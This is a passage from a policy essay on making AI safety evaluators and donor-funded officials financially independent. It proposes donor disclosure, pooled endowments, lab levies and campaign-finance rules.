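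A rule that made every AI safety group publish its donors would probably fail for the same reason as California's. A rule for evaluators alone would be much easier to defend. When a regulator or a lab relies on a group's report, the rule could require the group to name every donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of its budget, state whether those donors or their foundations own shares in the lab it tested, and put a dollar value on free model access. A group that wanted to protect its donors could decline the work. Such disclosure is practical, since Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists its donors, the amounts they gave, and its clients, which have included Anthropic and xAI. The rule would force the couple to say where the Anthropic shares are only if they supplied a large enough share of an evaluator's budget, so they would do better to disclose this voluntarily.

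Disclosure informs readers but leaves evaluators just as dependent on AI fortunes. Pooling donations would prevent donors from punishing a harsh report, provided they have no say in which evaluator gets the money. The pool would still shrink when AI shares fall, unless the donors endowed it with other assets. At METR's recent pace of $142 million a year, an endowment that paid out 5% annually would need about $2.8 billion, or 2.5% of the Anthropic founders' pledge at the listing price. The founders would have to sell shares to fund it and then give up any influence over it.

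A levy on the labs would provide steadier funding. Banks pay fees that fund their federal supervisors, and a fixed fee of about $24 million a year from each of the six companies in the White House accord would equal METR's recent commitments. A fee raises few questions about freedom of association, because nobody has to join anything or reveal a donor. But whoever distributes the money could withhold it from an evaluator whose findings embarrassed the government or a favoured company. Evaluators would be safest with several sources of money, including some private donors who don't care what officials think.

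Rules for donor-paid officials raise fewer constitutional problems, because a government may set conditions for its own staff. Agencies could publish each such official's name, employer and main funders, and extend the conflict-of-interest rule to companies in which a major funder has a large holding. The rules should cover only financial ties, because an agency that turned away fellows for belonging to the effective altruism movement would be punishing them for their associations.

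Congress could require a 501(c)(4) that gives money to a super PAC to name the people whose money it passed on. Arizona voters adopted a broader state version in 2022. A federal rule would have revealed who gave Public First Action its $5.5 million, and would also apply to Build American AI if it began to pay for campaigns. Donors who paid only for research or public education could stay private. Some donors would move their money to advertisements that discuss an issue without mentioning a candidate, so the rule would work best if it defined campaign spending to include such advertisements shortly before an election.
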